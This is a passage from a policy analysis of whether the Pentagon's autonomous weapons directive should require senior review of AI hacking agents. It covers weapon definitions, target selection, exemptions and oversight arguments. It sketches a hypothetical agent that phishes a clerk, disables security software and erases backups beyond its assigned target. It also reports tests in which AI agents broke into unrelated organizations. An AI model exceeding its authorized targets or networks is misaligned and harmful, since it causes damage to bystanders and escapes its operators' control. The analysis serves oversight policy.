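2. Is it a supervised system that attacks equipment in order to defend staffed bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks?
3. Is it a supervised system that attacks equipment in order to defend drones or other uncrewed vehicles?
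4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, meaning equipment?

One "yes" is enough to avoid a new senior review. Apart from the part about earlier reviews, the questions match the directive's four exemptions. The chart has no question about whether the proposed system is a weapon, which is obvious for a missile but not for software.

### Is the agent a weapon system?

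The directive's glossary refers to the DoD Dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system." Davis and Biller quote the military's definition as "one or more weapons with all related equipment," plus the materials, services, personnel and means of delivery needed to make them self-sufficient. An agent's language model, hacking programs and servers could all belong to such a system, but only if at least one part of it is a weapon.

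What a military service calls a tool is a poor guide to whether it is a weapon. The Air Force lists six defensive network programs as weapon systems, including one that controls traffic at the edge of its network and one that checks emails and phone calls for leaks. Davis and Biller explain that the label helps a program keep its funding. They also describe cyber capabilities as "a separate category from weapons and nonlethal weapons," so on their account these six programs don't seem to include any weapons.

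The Pentagon's Law of War Manual counts only some cyber capabilities as weapons and does not settle the question. Its chapter *Cyber Operations* (2015) describes how the law of war applies to cyber operations as "not well-settled." The Pentagon revised the manual in July 2023 but changed only 18 pages. *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from West Point's Lieber Institute, says cyber operations still needed more attention.

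Legal scholars distinguish what armed forces fight with from how they fight. *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare* (2013), by the retired Royal Air Force officer William Boothby, defines a weapon as a device or other object that creates an offensive capability against an enemy person or object. The test is the injury or damage it causes, not whether it works by impact or blast, so code that wrecks a turbine can be a weapon.

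The Tallinn Manual, a study of cyber operations by an international group of legal experts, also defines cyber weapons by the harm they cause or are meant to cause. If an attack stops a machine without breaking it, most of the experts counted this as damage when the owner has to replace physical parts. They disagreed about attacks that can be undone by reinstalling software, and would therefore disagree about whether a tool that erases a server's operating system is a weapon.

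Another view is that code is never a weapon, only a method of warfare. *Scenario 22*, a hypothetical case in an online legal guide from NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn (CCDCOE), discusses whether this is right. The argument for it is that the victim's own computer or turbine, not the software, does the damage by following bad instructions, so sending those instructions is a way of fighting, like an ambush.

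American practice does not fit this view. Congress assumes that some cyber capabilities are weapons, because it requires the Pentagon to report on those intended for use as weapons. Officials who had just deleted the exclusion would also struggle to argue that it had never excluded anything. They would most likely treat a cyber tool as a weapon if the military built it to disable, damage or destroy something.

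A tool for spying would not meet that test. An agent that copies email from a foreign ministry's network breaks nothing, and the Air Force already leaves software that only provides access out of its legal reviews. Even without the cyberspace exclusion, the directive would still exclude autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. But a service could not easily argue that an agent is not a weapon system if it will erase files as soon as someone changes its instructions. The argument would be stronger if engineers had removed the agent's ability to delete or alter anything.

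### Does the agent choose its own targets?

An agent that counts as a weapon is still exempt from senior review if it engages only targets its operator has selected. The directive defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement." It does not define engagement, but it treats an unintended engagement as a use of force. Selecting a target therefore means choosing something to use force on.

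Suppose an operator orders an agent to erase the software on the radar server in an enemy air defense headquarters. The agent sends a deceptive email to a clerk, obtains a password and logs in to the clerk's laptop. It then scans the network and moves to a file server. The operator chose neither machine, but the agent has not disabled either, so it has arguably used no force. Similarly, a cruise missile that plans its own route over villages does not engage them. The scan would not trigger senior review either, because a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify potential targets.

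The next computer belongs to a network administrator and runs security software that would raise an alarm. The agent turns the software off and locks the administrator out. It then finds that an outside contractor keeps a backup of the radar software, and it erases the backup so that nobody can restore the server. In both cases the agent has picked a machine that no operator named and disabled part of it. This is target selection, as it would be if a drone on its way to a bunker decided to destroy an anti-aircraft gun. When the agent erases the radar server, it engages the only target that a person selected.

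Officials could read "engage" more broadly or more narrowly than this. If every unauthorized login were an engagement, the agent would have begun selecting targets at the clerk's laptop, and almost any agent that finds its own way through a network would be autonomous. If only the final effect counted, an agent could disable fifty computers on its way to the server and remain semi-autonomous. Treating disabling a machine as an engagement, but not passing through it, fits the directive better because the directive links engagement to force. This also resembles the Air Force's distinction between software that provides access and software that disrupts or destroys. Small changes, such as adding a file or editing a log, would remain hard to classify.

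With the line drawn there, a service could keep its agent semi-autonomous by forbidding it to disable anything but the radar server. That would be a real restriction because intruders often need to get past security software.

The agent would not have to obey perfectly to count as semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" what an operator has selected, so its category depends on what it was designed to do, not on how it performs. A military agent that confused two similar names, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in Anthropic's tests, could still be classed as semi-autonomous, and the three senior officials might never review it. Under the directive, testers would be responsible for finding such a fault.

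### How precisely must the operator name the target?

An operator may select a specific target group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a whole class or model of tank. Just Security notes that the directive repeats the word "particular" in its examples, which suggests that descriptions such as "any armored vehicle" are too broad.

On a network, a list of eleven servers at the headquarters would be a specific target group. "Every computer running this version of the radar software" would not be one, because it describes a type of computer, just as a tank model describes a type of tank. An agent ordered to attack every such computer would be autonomous even if all the computers it found belonged to the enemy's military. An agent ordered to "stop the radars from sharing data" would also choose its own targets, since it would have to work out which machines to attack.

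"The headquarters network" is a harder case. It resembles a tank formation if the operators know roughly which machines belong to it. But administrators add and replace computers, and may move a program to a commercial data center that also serves civilians. An agent that followed the program there would be much like a drone chasing tanks from a scattered formation.

An operator often will not know the radar server's exact address before the agent gets inside. The directive has a rule for a similar problem with homing missiles. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, so the person firing cannot point out the exact object in advance. These missiles still count as semi-autonomous if the military's procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets are within the seeker's view when it switches on.

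Operators could do something similar by confining an agent to a block of addresses that they believe contains one radar server and nothing else like it. If the agent could search the whole internet for a matching server, the comparison would fail. Whether an agent needs senior review could therefore depend on a technical limit on where it can go.

The semi-autonomous exemption also requires that a weapon have no mode that its makers intend to be autonomous. A missile's modes are part of its design, but an operator can change what an AI hacking agent does by rewriting a sentence of its instructions. If a unit can replace "erase this server" with "find and erase whatever the radars depend on," the agent arguably already has an autonomous mode. The makers could reply that they never intended anyone to give the second order, but that argument would be more convincing if the software rejected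 it.

### The exemptions for defensive systems

The base-defense exemption covers supervised weapons that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations with personnel, or on ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard. The wording is not limited to missiles and mortar shells, though the drafters probably had those in mind. An intrusion that spreads through a base's computers in minutes could count as a time-critical attack.

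The 2023 edition extended this exemption to "networked defense," in which the weapon is not located at the base it protects. The phrase seems to refer to linked sensors and launchers, not to computer networks, but it would still help a service that wanted to exempt an agent running in a distant data center.

Supervising an agent is hard when it can delete files faster than a person can read its report. The exemption also covers only "local defense." Davis and Biller explain that military doctrine distinguishes internal defensive measures, which stay inside the defended network, from response actions, which take place outside it "without the permission of the owner."

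An agent that removes an intruder's malware from the base's own computers is clearly acting locally, and it may not be a weapon because the base owns those machines. If the agent follows the intruder to an outside computer and disables that machine, the defense is no longer local in any ordinary sense. The outside computer might belong to a hospital whose network the intruder had hijacked.

The vehicle-defense exemption, added in 2023, applies to supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. A military service could use it for an agent that protects a flying drone's computers from hackers. It would not cover an agent that guards an office network or an unstaffed data center.

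### Non-lethal force against equipment

The non-lethal exemption looks like the most useful one for offensive cyber tools. It requires no human supervisor, and it seems to cover erasing a military server or freezing a radar screen. If so, many agents that choose their own targets would not need senior review even without the exclusion.

However, the exemption applies only to weapons used "in accordance with" Directive 3000.03E, *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013). Ashton Carter signed that directive five months after he signed the first edition of 3000.09. In August 2026 the Department of War still listed it as current, last changed in 2018.

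Directive 3000.03E covers weapons "explicitly designed and primarily employed" to incapacitate people or equipment immediately while minimizing deaths, permanent injuries and undesired damage. It does not apply to "information operations, cyber operations, or any other military capability not explicitly designed" for that purpose.

The order's phrase "any other" suggests that its drafters saw cyber operations as a whole as a different kind of capability. It excludes such capabilities "even though they may have these effects to some extent." Davis and Biller appear to read the order the same way, since they cite it when they distinguish cyber capabilities from non-lethal weapons. A lawyer could still argue that the order excludes only some cyber operations, because a program written to freeze a radar for ten minutes is explicitly designed to incapacitate equipment and is less likely to injure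 anyone than a rubber bullet.

If 3000.03E does not apply to cyber operations, it is unclear whether a cyber tool can be used "in accordance with" it. On a loose reading it can, because using a cyber tool cannot violate a directive that sets no requirements for such tools. On a strict reading, the exemption covers only weapons that 3000.03E governs, so a cyber tool cannot qualify.

The strict reading has more support in the text. The references to 3000.03E in Directive 3000.09's passages on legal review include the words "where applicable." The exemption omits them, which suggests that the drafters assumed 3000.03E would apply to every exempt weapon. The strict reading also makes sense as policy. Developers of non-lethal weapons must study the effects on people before the military uses the weapon, so those who skip senior review still face a separate check. On the loose reading, the makers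 of a cyber tool would face neither senior review nor that check.

The best evidence for the loose reading is that the Department of Defense gave electronic attack as an example of the exemption in 2012, though it later dropped the example. Directive 3000.03E does not apply to electromagnetic jamming or intrusion either. If the exemption covered only weapons within that directive's scope, an ordinary jammer that chose its own targets would need senior review, even though it meets the exemption's other terms. But the example covered only "some forms" of electronic attack, so the drafters may have meant devices such as microwave weapons that stop vehicles.

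The flow chart does not mention 3000.03E. A program manager who relied on the chart would conclude that a tool for erasing servers was exempt. But the directive offers the chart only as an illustration that "can help determine" whether a weapon needs review, so the full policy should prevail where the two differ.

When it deletes the exclusion, the department could resolve this by adding a sentence that exempts non-lethal cyber tools. Few agents would then go to senior review. Without that sentence, its lawyers would have good grounds for sending even a harmless autonomous tool to the three officials, and cyber units would have a strong practical reason to argue for the loose reading.

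### Is data materiel?

Even on the loose reading, an agent must attack only materiel. The directive again relies on the DoD Dictionary, which has long defined materiel as the items needed to equip, operate, maintain and support military activities. A server qualifies. If an agent erases the server's software, one can describe the server as the target because the agent has stopped a piece of equipment from working.

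An attack that changes data but leaves the equipment working is a separate problem. For example, an agent might alter a few entries in a supply database so that a brigade receives the wrong spare parts. One could call military records "items" that support military activities, but the definition fits tanks and radios better.

If data is not materiel, the exemption would cover an agent that disables a whole server but not one that changes three lines of data on it. This odd result would probably be rare. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought data was not an "object" under the law of war. An official who agreed might decide that a tool that only alters records is not a weapon, in which case the directive would not apply to it.

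Reversibility also matters because 3000.03E describes non-lethal weapons as having "relatively reversible effects," measured by the time and effort needed to make the target work again. A server that technicians can restore from a backup in an hour would meet that standard more easily than one whose backups the agent had also destroyed.

An attack on a power grid is much harder to fit into the exemption. Older editions of the dictionary excluded utilities from materiel, and a power cut can kill patients, drivers or people who depend on electric heating. The attackers might argue that they intended no deaths, since 3000.03E allows non-lethal weapons to carry some risk of killing. But the makers must design such weapons to minimize that risk, and a tool that cannot distinguish a hospital's power supply from a barracks' would not meet this requirement. A tool that physically destroys a generator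 would not qualify either, because non-lethal weapons are supposed to work by means other than "gross physical destruction."

### Four cases

The table shows the likely results if the department deleted the exclusion but left the rest of the directive unchanged. It assumes that no earlier senior review covers the agent.

| Case | Is the agent a weapon system? | If an operator selects every target | If the agent selects targets |
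|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a military server | Probably, because the agent disables equipment | No senior review, because it is semi-autonomous | Senior review on the strict reading of the non-lethal exemption, none on the loose reading |
| Cutting power where deaths are foreseeable | Yes | No senior review, because it is semi-autonomous | Senior review |
| Covert access for intelligence | Probably not, if the agent cannot also damage or disable systems | The directive does not apply | The directive does not apply |
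| Expelling intruders from the military's own network | Doubtful, but the Air Force already calls some such programs weapon systems | No senior review | No senior review if the agent is not a weapon, or if it is a supervised system defending a staffed base from a fast attack; otherwise it depends on the non-lethal exemption |

Under the directive, senior review exists for weapons that choose their own targets. A missile that a person aims at a bunker doesn't need it, however many people are inside. Likewise, an agent that blacks out a city would not need it if an operator chose the substation, while an agent that picks which military servers to erase might. Other rules, including the law of war and the approvals for cyber operations, deal with whether the attack should happen.

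The intelligence agent would move into another row if its operators used it to erase the files it had found. The defensive agent would also need to be reassessed if its operators let it pursue intruders into other people's networks. It would then be a weapon and no longer be defending locally, so it could avoid review only under the non-lethal exemption. In both cases, the operators might change the agent's instructions without changing its code.

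### What would change for exempt agents?

If the exclusion were deleted, any agent that counted as an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon would have to meet the directive's general requirements for human judgment, testing and control, even if it did not go to the three senior officials for review. The same requirements would apply to ordinary scripted cyberweapons aimed at one chosen server.

For an agent sent against the radar server, allowing appropriate levels of human judgment might mean showing the operator which networks it may enter, what it may disable there and when it will ask for instructions.

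The limit on the geographic area of an attack would be harder to apply, because neighboring machines in a network may be in different countries. But the directive also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints," which could include a list of approved addresses or a ban on entering hospital systems. If the agent might lose contact with its operators inside a foreign network, its makers would need to build in a way for it to stop on its own.

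Realistic tests would need defenders who change passwords and set up decoys. If an agent is described as semi-autonomous, testers would also have to check whether it disables machines its operator never selected.

Some of the testing rules would be hard to apply to an AI hacking agent. After a software change, testers must identify any new "operating states," or conditions the system can be in. Engineers may be able to list these for a gun system, with states such as searching, tracking and firing. A language model's behavior depends on everything it has read during the operation, so testers could not list all its states. They could still run the changed agent through many simulated networks and compare the results with the old version's, but this would only give them an estimate of how often it fails.

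The services would have to certify that operators were trained and understood the agent's limits, and monitor whether changes in the agent or its surroundings called for more tests. Programs would also have to record why an exemption applied. The Pentagon would have its first written judgment on whether a particular AI hacking agent chooses its own targets.

The service or agency that owned the agent would do most of this work. The Pentagon's independent testing office approves test plans only for major programs and others it has chosen to oversee, and a cheap software tool might not be among them.

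Deleting the exclusion would leave a gap for tools that Cyber Command develops itself. The directive gives the main design and testing duties to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies, and requires the same organizations to submit weapons for senior review. It does not name Cyber Command among them. The general policy would still bind Cyber Command, because the directive applies to all combatant commands, but no one there would be specifically responsible for submitting an agent to the three officials. The drafters would need to add Cyber Command's commander to the list.

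## Do the reasons for senior review apply to AI hacking agents?

Most of the reasons for senior review apply to AI hacking agents that can disable or destroy things. Such an agent can attack the wrong target, and the officials who approve an operation cannot easily judge whether anyone can control the tool. The opposing arguments are good reasons to set lighter rules for many cyber tools than for missiles, but weaker reasons to exempt every cyber tool from the directive.

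Hardly anyone has published an argument about this question. Most of the relevant writing concerns autonomous weapons, cyber law or military AI in general, so applying it to senior review of AI hacking agents is an inference. Annett and Giordano, of the Pentagon's National Defense University, come closest in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025). They consider the directive's "scope and depth" insufficient for current AI and want Cyber Command to help prepare future versions, but they do not mention the cyberspace exclusion.

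The 2012 drafters did not settle the question of principle either. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2023), first published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in 2017, cites people familiar with the drafting. They called the exclusion "a pragmatic decision", because dealing with cyber would have delayed a policy the Pentagon urgently needed for robots. This agrees with Scharre's account, though he may have been one of Vignard's sources.

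Kahn (2023) writes in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the policy adds a formal check, senior review, for systems with "a certain elevated degree of autonomy", but neither bans nor permits any type of weapon. The case for extending senior review to AI hacking agents therefore depends on whether they carry the kinds of risk that led the Pentagon to want this check for drones and missiles.

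### Attacks on the wrong systems

The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. AI hacking agents can fail in this way. In the 2026 tests, models from several developers broke into organizations unrelated to their exercises.

Shared software could multiply such failures. Vignard points out that when many weapons run the same code, they all share its weaknesses. She was writing about hackers who attack physical weapons, but the point also applies to an agent's own mistakes. Suppose twelve cyber teams use agents built on the same language model, and the model tends to treat machines with similar names as belonging to the same organization. All twelve agents could make this mistake in different countries on the same night, before the first report reached headquarters. Twelve human teams would be less likely to make the same mistake at once.

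Militaries could reduce this danger by using several different models, but Vignard notes that differently built systems are harder to test together and may interact in unexpected ways.

One reply is that offensive cyber tools seldom repeat a mistake. The introduction to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), a collection of legal studies from NATO's cyber defense center, describes them as generally "single-use bespoke capabilities". Lawyers can study such a tool's intended effects in detail, and a flaw in software built for one air defense network is unlikely to affect many others. That description fit many tools in 2021, but it fits an AI hacking agent poorly, since much of an agent's appeal is that a unit can use it against a new network by giving it new instructions.

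Indirect harm is another concern. In a critique of the 2023 directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic object to the revised definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 edition referred to force "resulting in damage" to unintended targets, while the new one refers to force against them. They fear that the Pentagon would no longer try to prevent an infrastructure attack that harms civilians later.

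A defense official told the group that the change was meant to broaden the definition, which still covers unacceptable collateral damage, so the objection is somewhat overstated. But the underlying worry applies well to cyber operations, because much of their harm is indirect. An agent might correctly disable a military supply server and also stop deliveries to a hospital that relies on it.

The risk of hitting the wrong target is a strong reason to extend senior review to AI hacking agents. A misdirected computer intrusion can cause anything from a nuisance to a disaster, though the public evidence doesn't show how often a well-supervised military agent would hit the wrong target.

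### Crises with other countries

An agent that enters the wrong country's systems could make an opponent of a country that wasn't involved. Attackers often hack through hijacked computers in other countries. In the NATO center's volume, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, warns that an automatic response might hit the owner of a hijacked machine instead of the attacker. If the owner is a government, Deeks adds, it may well respond in kind.

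Explaining that the agent had made a mistake would not necessarily help, because an accidental breach of another state's sovereignty is still a breach, according to Liivoja and Väljataga.

Speed could make matters worse. Scharre has warned of "an accident that spirals out of control very badly", with wider effects than people could cause, because people cannot make as many errors as quickly. Vignard gives the example of two booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a biology textbook that normally sold for less than $40 was priced at more than $23 million, even though each program was following its rules correctly. She calls a military version of this a "flash conflict", in which automated systems escalate before anyone can step in. A hostile state might also start one deliberately.

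Other scholars think these fears are exaggerated. Deeks cites Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who argue that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation. A country that wants to retaliate may not have a suitable tool ready or know of a weakness in the right network. Leaders have also often hesitated to respond to hostile cyber operations, and few such operations had led to serious escalation by the time Deeks wrote.

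She argues that autonomy may weaken these restraints. An agent that can find its own way into a network needs less preparation, so a country could retaliate sooner. Signaling limited intentions is also harder when no person planned the particular action that the other side sees. This is plausible, but it is a prediction. The record of restraint comes mostly from operations that people ran, so it may be a poor guide to what agents would do.

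The danger of escalation supports some review of the tool, since officials could ask whether an agent stays within the networks it is allowed to enter. But they could not foresee, months before fielding, how a government would react in a particular crisis, so the people who approve the operation have to judge that.

### Approving a tool and approving an operation

Opponents of extending the directive can point out that military cyber operations already need approval, in some cases from the president. A second approval might seem redundant.

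Approving an operation means deciding whether to attack a particular network at a particular time and for a particular purpose, while approving a tool means deciding whether it does what its operators tell it to do in all the missions they are likely to give it. A commander can have excellent reasons for attacking a radar server but choose an agent that will not stay on the right network.

Small risks that look acceptable in each operation can also add up to a large one. Suppose an agent strays outside its permitted networks in one mission out of twenty, and the military uses it in fifty missions, each approved by a different official. If the failures are independent, the chance that it strays at least once is about 92%. Each official might reasonably have accepted a 5% risk, and none of them would have been responsible for the total.

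The distinction between a tool and the operation that uses it is less clear for older tools. Alec Tattersall, an officer in the Royal Australian Air Force, and Damian Copeland, a specialist in weapons law, write in the NATO center's volume that separating the two is particularly difficult in legal reviews of autonomous cyber tools. If programmers write a tool for one attack on one network, a lawyer who studies the tool also studies most of the operation. Senior review of the tool would then largely repeat the approval of the operation.

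But they also say that a tool would probably need another legal review if the military used it again for a different kind of operation. The military could reuse an AI hacking agent this way every week. That makes a separate check on the agent's general behavior more useful, because no single mission shows it.

The people who approve operations may also have little experience to base their decisions on. Tattersall and Copeland note that a cyber tool is unlikely to report back once it has finished its task, so evidence about its performance has to come from testing and training. Operators could design an agent to send back its logs, but they might have to leave that feature out to avoid detection.

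Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, gives another reason to examine the tool itself. A series of steps can do serious harm even if each step looks permissible. For example, an agent might read a file, log in to a second machine, change a setting and restart a service. An officer checking these one at a time might approve all four and later discover that together they had shut down a water plant's controls. The article mentions Directive 3000.09 but does not propose extending senior review to cyber tools.

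The existing approvals are therefore a good reason not to review single-use tools again, but not a good reason to exempt reusable agents from review. The official who approves an operation may already demand thorough test results, which would make the gap in oversight of these agents smaller than it appears, but outsiders can't check because the rules are secret.

### A less predictable kind of tool

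Senior review is mainly for weapons whose operators do not fully specify the targets. By this reasoning, an AI hacking agent given only a general goal needs review more than a scripted tool does.

The contrast between AI hacking agents and the tools of 2012 is easy to exaggerate. Liivoja and Väljataga call Stuxnet arguably the first highly autonomous weapon. But its makers had decided which type of equipment it would damage and how, while someone who tells an agent to "stop the radars from sharing data" leaves both choices to the agent.

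Vignard wrote that there was no way to test and verify that a system built on neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, would perform as requested, and that nobody could trace how it had reached its answer. This is too pessimistic for 2026, when testers can at least estimate how often an agent leaves its permitted scope by running it repeatedly.

Another of her concerns has held up better. People value AI partly because it finds solutions they would not have thought of, so operators get used to being surprised by it, and surprise becomes less useful as a warning. An operator who sees an agent log in to an unfamiliar contractor's machine may not know whether it has found a clever route, made a mistake or fallen for a decoy.

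A defender of agents could reply that nobody needs to predict every step. Tattersall and Copeland argue that reviewers should concentrate on whether a tool's effects are predictable or whether operators can limit them. An agent might reach the radar server by ten different routes and still be acceptable if it breaks nothing else. The standard is sensible, but someone has to test whether the agent meets it. They add that if reviewers cannot properly analyze a tool's normal use, the state will probably have to restrict or prohibit it.

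Senior review would not make a language model more predictable, because three busy officials cannot inspect one. Unpredictability is therefore a more direct argument for good testing than for senior review. Senior officials could, however, refuse a tool that tests poorly, a power that an engineer or a lawyer lower down may lack.

### Who should answer for the agent?

Even a reliable agent would transfer some decisions from people to software, and senior civilians should arguably accept responsibility for this before it happens. Oktenli writes that if a system finishes an action before anyone can intervene, the commander is responsible for the result without having made the decision. Without an earlier decision by someone senior, a junior officer might be blamed for the behavior of a tool that others chose to field.

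Deeks is more concerned about the balance of power inside a government. Autonomous cyber tools might give the armed forces more influence over decisions that affect foreign policy, and diplomats less. But she thinks they could also have the opposite effect, because engineers must set a tool's limits in advance and civilians could help set them. She writes that the outcome will depend on choices by legislatures, government leaders and the civilian agencies. By her account, the American military's weapons reviews have not involved non-military lawyers.

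Senior review would achieve only part of what she wants. Two of the three officials who sign in each round are civilians, but all three work at the Pentagon. Neither the State Department nor the Justice Department takes part.

The decision to make a tool available to many units comes before the decision to use it, and different people often make the two decisions. The reply that responsibility is already clear addresses only the decision to use the tool. Liivoja and Väljataga start from the position that a person decides to use an autonomous tool in particular circumstances and can be held responsible for the consequences. The president or the Secretary of Defense also authorizes secret cyber operations.

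Another reply is that civilians may not understand what they are signing. Deeks recalls that in 2013 the US government admitted it had given a surveillance court inaccurate descriptions of a phone records program. The descriptions were inaccurate partly because offices within the National Security Agency did not share an understanding of how their own system worked. Outsiders would find an AI hacking agent even harder to understand. This is a reason to give officials technical advisers and plain test results, and perhaps to expect less from their approval.

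Human Rights Watch doubts that senior review makes anyone accountable to the public, even for ordinary weapons. The Pentagon can waive the review in urgent cases, and an official at a January 2023 briefing would not discuss whether particular weapons had gone through it. The group also says the directive does not make clear what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. Cyber tools would probably be kept even more secret. Extending the review to AI hacking agents could give the Secretary a named person to blame while the public still did not know the agents existed.

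The argument about responsibility is mostly about values. Two people could read the same test report and still disagree because one thinks expert commanders should choose their own tools and the other thinks officials appointed by elected leaders should decide how much autonomy software gets.

### Non-lethal and reversible effects

Most cyber operations do not kill anyone, and technicians can often undo the damage. Peter Margulies, a law professor at Roger Williams University, argues in the NATO center's volume that the absence of direct attacks on people "mutes but does not eliminate" the concerns about autonomous weapons. He points out that attacks on hospitals, schools or traffic systems could still cause bodily harm.

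Some critics of autonomous weapons also consider targeting equipment less sensitive than targeting people. Human Rights Watch wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but it would accept rules that guarantee meaningful human control for other autonomous weapons. It says the directive's looser treatment of systems that defend bases against sudden attacks "may be legitimate".

Oktenli would also give an agent less freedom when more is at stake. The agent could act alone when the consequences were minor and reversible, but a person would have to approve anything that risked irreversible harm. Under this principle, the agent could take many cyber actions without approval.

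A reversibility standard is hard to apply when the agent has not identified the system it is affecting. Restarting an office computer is trivial, but restarting one that controls a patient's ventilator could be fatal, and the two may look much the same from inside a network. Calling an effect reversible also assumes skilled technicians with enough time and good backups, which a hospital in a poor country might lack.

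Margulies suggests that states plan repairs before they use autonomous cyber tools, for example by preparing a software patch for third countries whose networks the tools damage. This would reduce lasting harm, but it would not help people who needed the network before it was repaired. A government that wants to keep an operation secret may also be reluctant to send the patch.

Even if most cyber tools do little harm, such as freezing a screen, that doesn't justify also excluding those that can destroy a turbine. The directive already exempts some non-lethal weapons from senior review but still requires their makers to test them. Cyber tools that are similarly mild should be treated the same way.

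### Operations below the use of force

Many cyber operations seem too minor to count as force, so the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" would fit them poorly. Deeks writes that very few known cyber operations have caused enough damage to count as a use of force under the UN Charter, the treaty that limits when states may fight each other. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, gave examples of operations that would count: causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area, and disabling air traffic control so that planes crash.

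This argument partly confuses two meanings of "force". The Charter's threshold helps determine whether one country has acted unlawfully against another and how the victim may respond. The directive's standard concerns whether commanders and operators control a weapon, and it expressly covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force. A drone can destroy one truck during a war without anyone asking whether that strike alone would cross the Charter's threshold. The same should hold for an agent that wipes one military server.

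The argument does work for espionage. An agent that only copies files uses no force in either sense, so requiring human judgment over the use of force would give its designers very little guidance. The argument also works to some extent for minor disruption, because officials could reasonably disagree about whether locking an administrator out of an account for ten minutes is force.

Vignard gives the best support for treating cyber and physical weapons separately. She writes that cyber operations challenge concepts such as "territory" and "armed attack" in ways that physical weapons do not, and concludes that governments should not merge their international talks on the two subjects. But she warns that people who discuss them separately may miss how they interact. Applied to the directive, her reasoning supports writing rules for cyber tools rather than simply deleting the exclusion, but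 it does not support leaving those tools without review.

An operation below the Charter's threshold may also need more care because it often takes place in peacetime, when the owners of the computers an agent passes through have no reason to expect a military attack and their governments have more reason to be angry about one.

### The speed of defense

Some cyber defenses must act faster than people can. Deeks cites a 2016 Pentagon advisory report on Tutelage, a program that inspected three million packets (small units of network traffic) per second on an unclassified military network. Nobody could approve each of its decisions. Liivoja and Väljataga say that having a person second-guess an autonomous system at every step would likely defeat its purpose.

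This is a convincing argument against human approval of every action, but neither the directive nor senior review requires that. The officials would examine the tool before the military fielded it, and it could then act at full speed within the limits they had approved. Deeks makes a similar point about civilian oversight in general, writing that even if autonomy is critical at the moment of attack, "there is ample room in advance" to shape it.

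A defensive program that blocks traffic on the military's own network needs little senior attention, since its mistakes mostly inconvenience the military. The danger is greater when the program follows an attacker into someone else's computers. Vignard recounts Edward Snowden's allegation that a National Security Agency program called MonsterMind might one day strike back automatically at the source of an attack. Snowden warned that an error could start a war by accident.

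Liivoja and Väljataga think defensive tools of this kind raise harder legal questions than offensive ones. Someone planning an attack usually has time to study the target, but a tool that counterattacks automatically has to identify the threat, find its source and choose a response within moments. Speed is therefore most valuable when the agent has the least time to find out whom it will hit.

A more serious objection is that senior review would slow updates. When attackers discover a new technique, defenders may want to change an agent within days, and a review that takes months would leave the old version in place. This objection would be strong if every update needed senior review, but the directive requires another review only for substantial changes.

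### Delay and rival states

Rivals may deploy autonomous cyber tools without waiting for American reviews. Deeks reports that Russian officials have described AI as a key to dominating cyberspace, and that China also appears committed to autonomous cyber tools. The Modern War Institute reports that in mid-2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the most advanced AI models would fundamentally reshape cyber operations within months.

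Oktenli agrees that slowing autonomous systems to human speed would give rivals an advantage. The article instead proposes building limits into the system, with a separate mechanism that blocks unauthorized actions regardless of the AI model's output. Oktenli argues that commanders who cannot set reliable limits will not feel able to use the system where the stakes are highest. On this view, a check on the system can make the military faster, because commanders will trust the system enough to use it.

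Annett and Giordano accept that human involvement can slow decisions but think the delay improves them. They argue that only people can judge whether the expected harm is proportionate. This argument better supports asking a person before a dangerous action than having three officials review a tool months earlier.

None of these authors estimates how much harm a delay before fielding would do. The harm might be small if officials review a tool while engineers are still finishing it, or large if a secret flaw in an enemy's network disappears in the meantime. A rival that fields agents without checking them also risks having them attack the wrong network or fail during an operation. The argument about rivals rules out a slow review, but not all review.

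### Disagreements about facts and about values

More evidence could settle some of these disputes. Others would remain even if everyone had the same evidence.

| Disagreement | Facts or values? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How often would a military agent attack the wrong systems? | Facts | Repeated tests on realistic networks that include bystanders' machines |
| Would agents make escalation more likely? | Facts | Exercises in which agents from different developers face each other, and records of past incidents |
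| Do the officials who approve operations already check the tool? | Facts | The secret rules for approving operations, and examples of how officials apply them |
| How much would delay help rivals? | Mostly facts | Actual review times, and how quickly cyber tools become obsolete |
| How much delay is an avoided accident worth? | Values | Agreement on how to weigh military advantage against harm to outsiders |
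| When does damage to equipment deserve a senior official's attention? | Mostly values | Agreement on acceptable harm, with evidence about indirect effects |
| Should a civilian answer for the tool as well as the operation? | Values | Agreement on how much discretion commanders should have |

Suppose tests showed that an agent disables a bystander's computer in one mission out of a hundred. A general at war might accept that rate because the alternative could be a bombing raid. A diplomat might reject it for peacetime operations that cross friendly countries' networks. Both would accept the test results, but they would disagree about whose losses matter and how much risk the military may impose on people outside the conflict.

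## What form could a review of AI hacking agents take?

The Pentagon could probably put a few AI hacking agents through its existing procedure if officials approved each one for a range of uses and let engineers update it within that range. If every software update needed senior review, the procedure would soon become unworkable. Congress or the Pentagon could instead narrow the exclusion, write separate rules for cyber tools, check agents when approving operations, or require more reports. One Senate bill from 2026 would narrow the exclusion to non-lethal tools. The other proposals to update the directive mostly concern drones and targeting software.

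### The record of senior review

Nobody used senior review in its first ten years. Breaking Defense reported in 2019 that, according to a department spokesperson, the rules had not yet made any program go through the process. Horowitz confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022).

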